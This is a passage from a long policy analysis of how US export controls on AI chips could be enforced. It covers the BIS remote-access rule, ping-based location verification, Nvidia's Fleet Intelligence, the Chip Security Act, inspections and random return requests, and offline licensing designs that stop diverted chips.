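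BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an owner transfers chips within a country, or switches them from a permitted use to serving Chinese customers above the threshold, the licence requirement can apply even if the owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already provided Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Sellers also now need a licence to send advanced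 chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exception for some US-headquartered users. In 2023, having a newly formed Singaporean parent company was enough for Megaspeed to avoid a licence, but it would no longer be enough.

These powers suit companies like Megaspeed. A data-centre owner in Malaysia has an address, contracts and a bank that investigators can start from. It probably also wants to buy more chips, so BIS can threaten its future supply, and local authorities may agree to inspect its buildings. The rule still depends on what the parties know about the final customer, so shell companies could hide some rentals.

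US authorities have little leverage over a closed cluster in China. If it runs on smuggled chips, its operator doesn't rent computing power from anyone abroad, and somebody already broke the older rules when the chips entered the country. The operator can't lawfully buy more chips, so the threat of future export restrictions has little effect. On paper, US law can still reach the operator. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, US export rules follow the goods, and BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself. But to try someone for a crime, the Justice Department would generally need another country to extradite them.

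The rule could even move more chips into closed clusters. Epoch AI believes that earlier restrictions in October 2023 and April 2025 increased the incentive to smuggle. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia has more reason to pay someone to bring them to China, where US officials will find it much harder to learn who has them.

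## Location checks under Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Defenders of device identities can reasonably reply that location checks could expose a closed cluster even if revocation has no effect on it. Enforcers could expect every exported chip to report its location regularly. If an operator isolated a diverted chip by taking it offline, its reports would stop, and their absence would expose the operator.

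Nvidia says it will require some customers to use a tool that can locate their chips, and Congress is considering a bill that could extend location checks to most exported AI chips. The strength of a missing report as evidence of diversion depends on who has to report and how many lawfully held chips also fail to report.

### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification sets a limit on how far a chip can be from a server at a known location. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains the method, which needs no satellite receiver and probably no new hardware. In outline:

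1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, as in attestation.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip's distance D from the landmark satisfies

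D ≤ v × t / 2

The time is halved because the signal travels out and back. In optical fibre, v is about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond.

Suppose a chip's owner has registered it in Singapore, and a landmark there gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 400 km away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

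A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 km, which fits a chip in Shenzhen or one in Singapore with a poor connection. Internet traffic often takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a packet from Moscow travels 11,050 km to reach New York, about 7,500 km away. The chip also needs time to sign, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one.

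Several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. IAPS estimates that such methods are accurate to within roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. With excellent landmark coverage, recent algorithms have a median error below 10 km. Country-level accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but some countries are harder to tell apart. Seoul is about 600 km from Qingdao in China, and Gdansk in Poland is about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

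A cautious verifier could assume that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, the limit for any cable or radio link. The 4-millisecond reply would then mean that the chip is within 600 km instead of 400. But the check would also fail to confirm the location of more chips that are in the right place. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS suggests that this could happen in more than half of cases, although better calibration might reduce the number.

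Well-resourced operators may be able to falsify the results of location checks. Because someone with physical access to a chip might extract a stored key, Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by their hardware characteristics.

The method is inexpensive by chip industry standards. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimate up to $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. They report that a rudimentary version already works on the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

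The checks can't start until someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network. A chip in a shipping container or a warehouse can't reply, so smugglers who divert it before installation leave no gap in its reports. Enforcers would notice the diversion only if they knew when the first report was due.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud firms

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring GPUs across data centres. At the time, Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The software is free and open source. It locates chips and lets owners monitor the chips' condition and verify their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To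 Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified to the Senate about Megaspeed, Nvidia said it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia describes the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

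The requirement leaves out many of the places where a diverted chip could end up. It does not apply to US cloud companies, or to universities, governments and firms that run chips only for themselves. Nvidia did not specify which chip models the requirement covers or whether it applies to chips already sold. Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025.

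Nvidia named no penalty for a neocloud that does not report. Nvidia could presumably refuse to sell the firm more chips or to support the ones the firm already has. But Megaspeed kept getting chips from other suppliers after a similar refusal, so this penalty would work only if distributors and server makers also refused.

The requirement would have applied to Megaspeed. Regular reports could have given Nvidia an earlier and more reliable count than its audit did. But they would not have settled the dispute about the 50,000 missing chips, because chips stored in warehouses, where Nvidia later said most of them were, would have sent no more reports than chips smuggled into China and kept offline.

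Some of the burden falls on honest firms. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that properly vetted customers there already face new compliance requirements under BIS's remote-access rule. He worried about "vilifying an entire region", but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. Because these customers want more chips, Nvidia and BIS have influence over them.

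### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would let the US government require location checks whether or not chip makers wanted them. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in May 2025. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes.

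In June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a version of the Chip Security Act to the House bill it would amend. In November, the Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which relays a Politico report. Congress had not passed the Act by then.

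Under the June text, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary adds. The text permits four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
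- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of them or another entity the Secretary considers reliable
- ping-based location verification
- any other method, or combination, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, a Malaysian neocloud might have to answer pings, while a US cloud company might vouch for its own chips abroad. The duty covers export-controlled chips and computers designed or marketed for data centres when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States.

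The Act is about detection, and a chip that met only its basic requirements would keep working wherever smugglers took it. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But these clauses don't forbid the Secretary from requiring them. The Secretary must also study ways to prevent unauthorised use of chips and may later require "enhanced" mechanisms on new exports, so a future administration might try to use the Act for more than detection.

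A change in the Act's wording between March and June matters a great deal for the argument from silence. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the March committee text, under which the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June text changes "includes" to "may include". If the Secretary left the duty out, a company that noticed a chip had stopped reporting might have no obligation under the Act to tell the government.

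Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the Act allows audits to be merely "periodic", which could give smugglers time to prepare. Rehman's other objection is that the Act allows a year for the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. If Congress passed the bill this month and the Secretary used all the time allowed, those requirements would arrive in December 2027. Enhanced mechanisms could take about four years.

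The government would have few extra staff to act on the results. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS's extra work would require the equivalent of ten full-time employees, costing $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Their tasks would include writing the regulations, processing licence applications and identifying unlicensed exporters.

### Inspections, cameras and return requests

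CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of location methods in 2026. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They assessed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation mechanisms. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, one of the geolocation mechanisms, met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

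They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two successful methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is plausible, since an extra ping costs almost nothing once the servers are running, while every inspection needs people on site. However, the scenarios all share the same model, so they are not independent tests. The comparison also counts only detections, and an inspector who finds a diverted chip may be able to do more about it than a server that has stopped receiving responses from one. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and recommends inspections as a supplement, especially for following up.

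Avellar and Grunewald, writing for IAPS, reach similar conclusions on those two methods but are more positive about some others.

| Method | Meets all four CSET criteria | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Ping-based verification | Yes | High |
| Sending chips in for inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
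| Satellite or network-based location | No | Not rated |

Avellar and Grunewald want the company to submit its inventory, rack map, shipping records and the names of its representatives before a physical inspection. Inspectors would then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, look for tampered labels and confirm that the machines work. Since smugglers have allegedly shown inspectors dummy servers, the strongest check is to power on a chip and have it sign a challenge. Physical inspections are expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for sites where another check has found something odd.

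Video is cheaper. Fixed cameras could cover the server hall and each other, so that anyone tampering with one would appear on another. An auditor could instead direct staff around the building over a live video link, giving unpredictable instructions such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an operator might substitute AI-generated video, and this kind of weakness is probably why CSET gave the method a lower rating.

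Their most unusual proposal is the random return request, which exposed the loss of chip 4471 in the earlier hypothetical case. BIS would keep a registry of chips and owners, pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office. The deadline leaves little time to bring a chip back from another country. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock and begin with a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

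BIS could detect large-scale diversion by asking a company to send in a small random sample of its chips. If a share m of the chips is missing and BIS requests n of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. With 5% missing, 20 requests have a 64% chance of including a missing chip, and 60 requests have a 95% chance. If Megaspeed had really lost 50,000 of its 136,000 chips, ten requests would have had about a 99% chance. Staff would still have to check that each chip they received was the one they requested, because smugglers could move a serial number to another chip or send a replica. CSET's low opinion of the security of mail-in inspections suggests that this is a real weakness. Having the chip sign a challenge on arrival would help here too.

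Return requests also work for air-gapped sites, because a courier does not need a network connection. But BIS can send requests only to owners it knows about, and inspectors can visit only buildings they have located and are allowed to enter. Avellar and Grunewald attribute the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear-weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly to its heavy reliance on facility-based inspections. Such inspections could miss a closed cluster of smuggled chips just as they could miss an undeclared nuclear site.

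### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. According to Newsroom America, he said their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Less than three weeks later, it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which makes his account easier to believe, at least for basic location checks.

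Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that a location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The feasibility objection looks weaker now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, although that falls well short of all exports. The objection about context is correct. Location checks would have shown nothing wrong with the chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from Southeast Asia, and BIS had to address such rentals with a separate rule. Location checks can still show that a chip has left the country where its owner is supposed to keep it. BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after their first export, according to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress in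 AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Other critics worry about security and surveillance. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) warns in its subtitle of "building an attack surface", meaning that the mechanism could give hackers a new way in. It also argues that attaching the Act to the defence bill is inhibiting debate. Foreign buyers may suspect that the mechanism does more than check location. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, relays a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over claims that the company's chips could be tracked and remotely shut down. Customers who believed such claims might buy chips from other countries. The Act allows the Secretary to waive its requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness.

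The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that checking a chip's location is very different from reading a customer's data. It contrasts the proposal with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a deliberate backdoor for law enforcement. It also says location data would stay with companies, which would tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text, however, would let the Secretary verify the location of exported chips and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. The Act does not require a live feed to the government, but whether the group's assurance holds depends on how the Secretary uses those powers.

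Lawful air-gapped data centres can't answer pings. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says they could use on-site audits instead. This is a good solution for the sites, but some lawful chips will then never send a report, and enforcers must be able to tell them apart from smuggled ones.

### What a silent chip proves

Suppose companies have exported 1,000,000 chips under a reporting requirement, and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them, none of which report. If 5% of the remaining 980,000 are lawfully offline, another 49,000 chips don't report either. Of the 69,000 chips that don't report, about 29% are diverted.

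Even here, a chip's silence raises the probability of diversion from 2% to 29%. But an investigator who picked a silent chip at random would still find a lawful one more than two-thirds of the time.

Now suppose owners must declare their offline sites and let auditors check them. If this reduces the share of lawful chips that are silent without explanation to 0.2%, only 1,960 lawful chips remain under suspicion alongside the 20,000 diverted ones, and the diverted share of suspected chips rises to 91%.

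| Situation | Lawful chips with unexplained silence | Diverted chips with unexplained silence | Diverted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 49,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
| Honest, audited declarations | 1,960 | 20,000 | 91% |
| Half the diverted chips falsely declared as offline | 1,960 | 10,000 | 84% |

The last row shows why someone has to audit the declarations. If smugglers list half their chips at fictitious offline sites, silence is still a good sign of diversion among the chips that remain under suspicion, but 10,000 diverted chips go undetected.

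Keeping the unexplained silence rate to 0.2% would also take some work. At the Illinois study's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, about 4,400 of the 980,000 lawful chips would fail permanently each year. That is more than double the 1,960 allowed, so owners would have to report dead chips promptly, and BIS might want to inspect some of them. Network faults, delayed installations and firms that forget to update the registry would add to the unexplained silences.

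If the ten extra employees that the CBO expects divided 21,960 unexplained chips among themselves, each would have about 2,200 to investigate. In practice there would be far fewer cases than chips, because chips would disappear by the server or the shipment. Even so, more leads help only if somebody can pursue them, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible.

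Regulators can learn more from the pattern of chips that stop reporting than from a simple count. IAPS suggests that they look for chips that stop reporting or give implausible locations. The Information reported that DeepSeek's suppliers dismantled servers after an inspection. If they did, then under a reporting requirement hundreds or thousands of chips from the same building might have stopped replying within days, which would be hard to explain as a series of hardware faults.

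### After the reports stop

A missing report identifies a particular chip. Revocation requires that identity, which investigators often lacked in the diversion cases. With it, they can look up the chip's buyer, its last known location and the other chips in the same order. BIS can send an inspector or ask for the chip back. If the buyer has no good explanation, Nvidia can stop selling to it, and BIS can refuse licences or add the company to the Entity List.

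Stopping a smuggling ring quickly matters because rings make repeated shipments. If a ring moves 1,000 chips a month and enforcers stop it after two months instead of ten, it diverts 2,000 chips instead of 10,000. This is the strongest argument for location checks, and it doesn't depend on the final operator's cooperation. The middlemen who buy the chips need to stay in business in Singapore or Malaysia, where investigators can reach them, even if the cluster they supply doesn't rely on anyone outside it.

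The first 2,000 chips keep working, though. The issuer can now revoke their certificates with some confidence because it knows which ones are missing. In the earlier calculation, reporting could raise d, the share of diverted chips identified, from a quarter to nearly all. But w, a closed cluster's dependence on outsiders, is still zero, so revoking its chips' certificates does not stop any of its work. Only chips designed to stop working when they can't report would change that, and the Chip Security Act does not require them.

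Investigators may also learn little about where a chip went after it stopped reporting, because its last report gives only the place it left. If the buyer was a shell company that has since dissolved, and the chip is now in a Chinese data centre that US officials cannot enter, investigators may be unable to trace it any further.

Chips sold before a reporting requirement takes effect do not have to report, so nobody can treat a missing report from them as suspicious. The Act would apply only to exports and transfers made after the rule is in place. A lawful resale could bring an older chip under the requirement, but smugglers are unlikely to submit theirs. The Act would therefore miss all 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, along with any exported before the Secretary finishes the rule.

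Lawful owners could still enrol older chips voluntarily, since Avellar and Grunewald expect makers to add ping-based verification through a firmware update. Each enrolment would leave fewer chips unaccounted for. But owners might have many innocent reasons not to enrol, and if they had no duty to report, investigators would again face a large pool of non-reporting chips that are mostly lawful.

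## Proposed licences without which a chip stops working

Revocation and location checks both leave a diverted AI chip running. Offline licensing would change the chip so that it works only while it holds a current licence signed by the authority in charge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing. When that amount runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner supplies another licence.

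Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless its licence is renewed, so an authority can stop a diverted chip by withholding the next licence. Today, the authority has to reach the chip or find someone with power over its operator. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls the licensing approach a "deadman's switch", a term for controls such as the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. Petrie's reason for it is that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. The stolen harvesters received their lock command over a communications link. A chip in an air-gapped hall has no such link, but its licence would still expire.

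All four conditions for revocation to work would then hold inside the chip, because it checks the licence and controls the computation that every operator needs. In the earlier sum, the licence issuer would be a contact with w = 1, even for a cluster that needs nothing else from outside.

### The 2024 firmware design

In January 2024, reports from the research organisation RAND and from CNAS (2024) proposed licences of this kind. CNAS suggested linking a chip's operating licence to the terms of its export licence, starting with firmware updates for chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Petrie then worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, aiming for one that chip makers could add to existing chips within a year.

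Each licence in this design is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use up in just under a week. Ninety days of continuous use at that speed would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles.

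The chip handles the licence as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it confirms that its firmware has the maker's signature.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that has its own ID, a higher number than any licence it has already used, a sensible allowance and a valid signature. The firmware contains the regulator's public key for checking the signature.
3. If it finds no valid licence, it displays an error, requests more licences and does no computing.
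4. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to its allowance.
5. It then works normally while the allowance counts down.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, it halts and returns to step 2.

If chip 4471 had this firmware, the regulator would stop signing licences for it after discovering that it had been diverted. The chip would halt once it used up its last licence, even if nobody ever checked its certificate.

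Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track the time a chip spends running. O'Gara and colleagues list other possible measures, including arithmetic operations, energy and data moved to memory. They also describe a version in which the chip slows down instead of stopping. That would disrupt a lawful owner less if a licence arrived late, but a smuggler could still sell the slower chip.

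### What the hardware must already do

The firmware check is only as strong as the hardware beneath it. The 2024 design ranks the features it relies on:

| Hardware feature | What it guards against | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | Altered firmware, or an old version without the licence check | High |
| Permanent memory that the owner can't easily change | Using a licence twice, or on another chip | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start |
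| Attestation of the firmware version and used licences | Owners who keep old firmware or save up licences | Medium |
| Several independent usage meters | False readings of how much the chip has run | Medium |
| Tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging | Physical changes to the chip | Medium |

Rollback protection uses a counter that can only go up. The counter stores the oldest firmware version the chip will accept, so an owner who has installed the licensing firmware and raised the counter can't return to earlier firmware. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists both firmware verification and rollback protection, so Petrie infers that the chip has everything ranked "high".

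It is less clear how much secure memory the H100 has left for recording used licences. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits in its fuses, each of which can be set once and never reset. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits would last about 25 years with 90-day licences, less than two years with weekly ones and just over three months with daily ones. A chip with too little memory could instead generate a random number each time it starts and wait for a licence issued for that number, but its owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart.

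### Delivery on a physical drive

In offline licensing, the chip needs no connection to the regulator. Staff at an air-gapped site would collect their chips' IDs, send them to the regulator from another computer by email or through a web portal, and carry the signed licences back in on a drive. Nvidia's customers already renew some driver licences this way at isolated sites. A lawful air-gapped data centre could therefore comply with a licensing rule, even though it can't answer location pings.

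In the 2024 design, a regulator decides who gets a licence, because a chip maker might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. The maker could still distribute the licence files from its existing servers. Regulators could also ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are used for.

### Thousands of switches in one chip

The firmware design has only one check, so an attacker who defeats it gets a working chip. In 2025, Petrie proposed instead building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block would do a simple part of the chip's normal work, such as addition or passing data left or right, and would stop when its own authorisation ran out. A chip with even a few idle blocks would produce faulty results.

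When the power comes on, each block sets its allowance to zero and generates a random number. The chip collects these numbers, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which returns a signed licence for each one. The block checks the signature, adds to its allowance and subtracts one for every operation it performs. Because the numbers change, an old licence will not work. The blocks hold only the authoriser's public key, so an attacker who reads them learns no secret.

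An attacker would have to bypass all or most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If an attacker has a 99.9% chance of bypassing each block and the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all n blocks is 0.999ⁿ, or about 37% for 1,000 blocks and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000. If all the blocks share a design flaw, an attacker who finds it could defeat them together, so Petrie recommends several different block designs on the same chip, some of which would use no cryptography.

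The blocks would take up little space. Each needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The larger problems would be in engineering. Designers would have to fit the blocks in among the chip's other circuits, and a faulty block could stop a lawful owner's chip.

Licences for this design could still be carried on a drive, though more data would have to leave the site. With 10,000 blocks per chip and 16 bytes per random number, a request for 10,000 chips would be about 1.6 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick. But security staff at a classified site may not want to send out gigabytes of random-looking data, since they can't easily tell it from encrypted secrets. Petrie acknowledges this concern but puts the output at only about 10 kilobytes, apparently for a chip with fewer blocks.

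### Newer designs and the lack of a prototype

The 2025 proposal exists only on paper, and Petrie reports no test chip. In 2024 he estimated that the firmware version would take about three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust form, but no public demonstration has followed. In April 2026, Ansari cited a review that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. He says on-chip metering, which counts a chip's use, needs further research.

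The main alternative to many small blocks is a separate "guarantee processor" inside a protective enclosure, which monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Its designers call this FlexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. A July 2024 memo on Yoshua Bengio's website argued that local checks like these would make chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. That is more plausible for rules about what a chip computes than for rules about who may own it, because the processor can inspect the chip's workload but cannot detect that a broker has resold the chip.

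Ansari compares these designs with a cheaper one that would reuse the counters already in Nvidia's chips.

| Design | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of security blocks | Many separate checks to defeat | No single protective boundary around them |
| Enclosed guarantee processor | Easier to protect physically | Single point of failure; unknown effect on speed |
| Existing performance counters | Lowest cost | Made for debugging, and the weakest against a hostile owner |

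He suggests using the counters soon for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and developing the enclosed processor for settings that need more assurance. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, which would then take another four years to spread widely. If the firms had started in April 2026, licensed chips would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

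Some chips already on the market need a licence for some of their functions. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Intel On Demand, under which customers buy licences to unlock features in a processor they already own. Nvidia also restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler than the mining restriction, because the chip wouldn't have to detect what kind of program it was running. Neither precedent shows how well a licence check would resist an owner willing to spend millions to defeat it.

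### How long a diverted chip would keep running

Even a perfect licensing system would stop a chip only after a delay. Suppose licences last 90 days, and the authority refuses to renew a diverted chip's licence. The chip would keep working until its current licence expired, which could take anywhere from almost no time to almost 90 days, depending on when it was last renewed. If diversions are spread evenly over the licence period, the average delay is 45 days.

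The authority may not know about the diversion when the renewal request arrives. If it keeps renewing until someone discovers the diversion after 200 days, the chip runs for those 200 days and then for whatever remains of its current licence. The average is now 245 days and the maximum 290. In general, if licences last L days and a diverted chip goes on getting renewals for D days,

average running time = D + L/2, and maximum = D + L

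| Licence length | Next renewal refused: average (maximum) | Renewals continue for 200 days: average (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3.5 (7) | 203.5 (207) |
| 30 days | 15 (30) | 215 (230) |
| 90 days | 45 (90) | 245 (290) |
| 365 days | 182.5 (365) | 382.5 (565) |

Shortening the licence from 90 days to seven stops a diverted chip 41.5 days sooner on average, whether renewal is refused at the first request or only after an investigation. Refusing the first renewal instead of waiting for an investigation stops the chip 200 days sooner. The proof an owner must give to renew therefore matters far more than the length of the licence.

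In the simplest version of the 2024 design, the owner proves very little, so a front company in Singapore could email the regulator the IDs of chips that are already in Shenzhen and forward the licences it gets back. Random numbers from the chips wouldn't prevent this, because the front company could forward those too. To refuse a diverted chip at its first renewal, the regulator would need evidence that's harder to relay, such as a timed location reply. At an air-gapped site, an auditor could instead visit and have the chips sign a challenge.

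Without such evidence, 200 days may be optimistic. Some of the servers in the Super Micro case had been in China for ten months when prosecutors filed charges, which would make the average about 350 days. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, investigators and journalists have detected only a quarter of all smuggling, and a regulator that renewed on request would keep licensing the undetected chips indefinitely.

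A licence measured in clock cycles doesn't run down while a chip is unpowered, so the 45 days are days of use and could begin months after the diversion. But in the basic 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current licence. Smugglers who dismantle a server and ship it abroad would need a fresh licence to restart it, and in the 2025 design they would have to request one after it arrived. The 45-day average applies best when a company changes hands or takes on a forbidden customer without moving or restarting its chips.

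An owner with two unused 90-day licences could keep a chip running for another 180 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Under the 2024 design, regulators would require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before issuing more. The 2025 design goes further by tying each licence to a random number that changes every time the chip starts.

Even in the slow case, a closed cluster would lose most of its computing. A cluster of 10,000 diverted chips with no licence requirement, losing 5% of its chips a year, would provide about 36,000 chip-years of work in four years, and certificate revocation would not reduce that. If all the chips stopped after 245 days, the cluster would provide about 6,600 chip-years, or 18% as much. If they stopped after 45 days, it would provide about 1,200, or 3%.

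### Chips already sold

The licences have no effect on a chip that never installs the licensing firmware. The 2024 design could in principle cover chips already in use, since the H100 appears to have the necessary features, but somebody has to install the update and raise the rollback counter. Petrie suggests that governments compel owners to do this if they can. Otherwise, governments could make it a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases, and makers could require it to keep a device's warranty valid.

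These incentives work on companies that expect to buy more chips lawfully. The operator of a smuggled cluster has no warranty to lose and good reason not to install the update. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already brought into China would therefore run until they failed or became obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of chips without such mechanisms grows with every year of delay, so they consider approaches that owners can retrofit especially valuable.

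An operator of a closed cluster can also skip firmware updates, so a flaw in the licensing firmware can remain exploitable there indefinitely, even after the maker fixes it. For a chip smuggled before its first update, the licensing is only as secure as the firmware installed at the factory. Petrie recommends thorough testing of every release, independent reviewers and rewards for people who report faults.

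### Signing keys and outages

A certificate issuer that loses control of its key causes confusion about which chips are genuine, but a licence issuer that does so could lose control of every chip it licenses. Someone who stole the regulator's private key could sign unlimited licences for any chip, including those in closed clusters. If someone destroyed the key and every copy, no chip would get another licence, and all of them would stop permanently. The chip maker's firmware key needs equal protection, because a thief could use it to sign firmware without a licence check.

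Petrie's remedy is to divide the authority to approve licences. If three regulators hold separate keys and any two can approve a licence, a thief needs two keys, and the system still works if one regulator loses its key. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, independently of the others. The chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The same calculation applies to losing at least two keys if each has a 1% chance of loss. The real risk would be higher if the regulators bought the same faulty equipment, because the chances would no longer be independent. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that keys stolen for one batch can't license the others.

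A weakness in the signature method would be worse, since an attacker could forge licences without stealing anything. Petrie's main security block uses a common signature method called ECDSA and has the public key hardwired into the circuit, so nobody could change either after manufacture. He recommends adding blocks that use other methods, including quantum-resistant ones. This advice looks more urgent now, because McGuire notes that the National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption the day before Nvidia's chief executive testified to the Senate in December 2026. They warned that AI advances had put current systems at risk.

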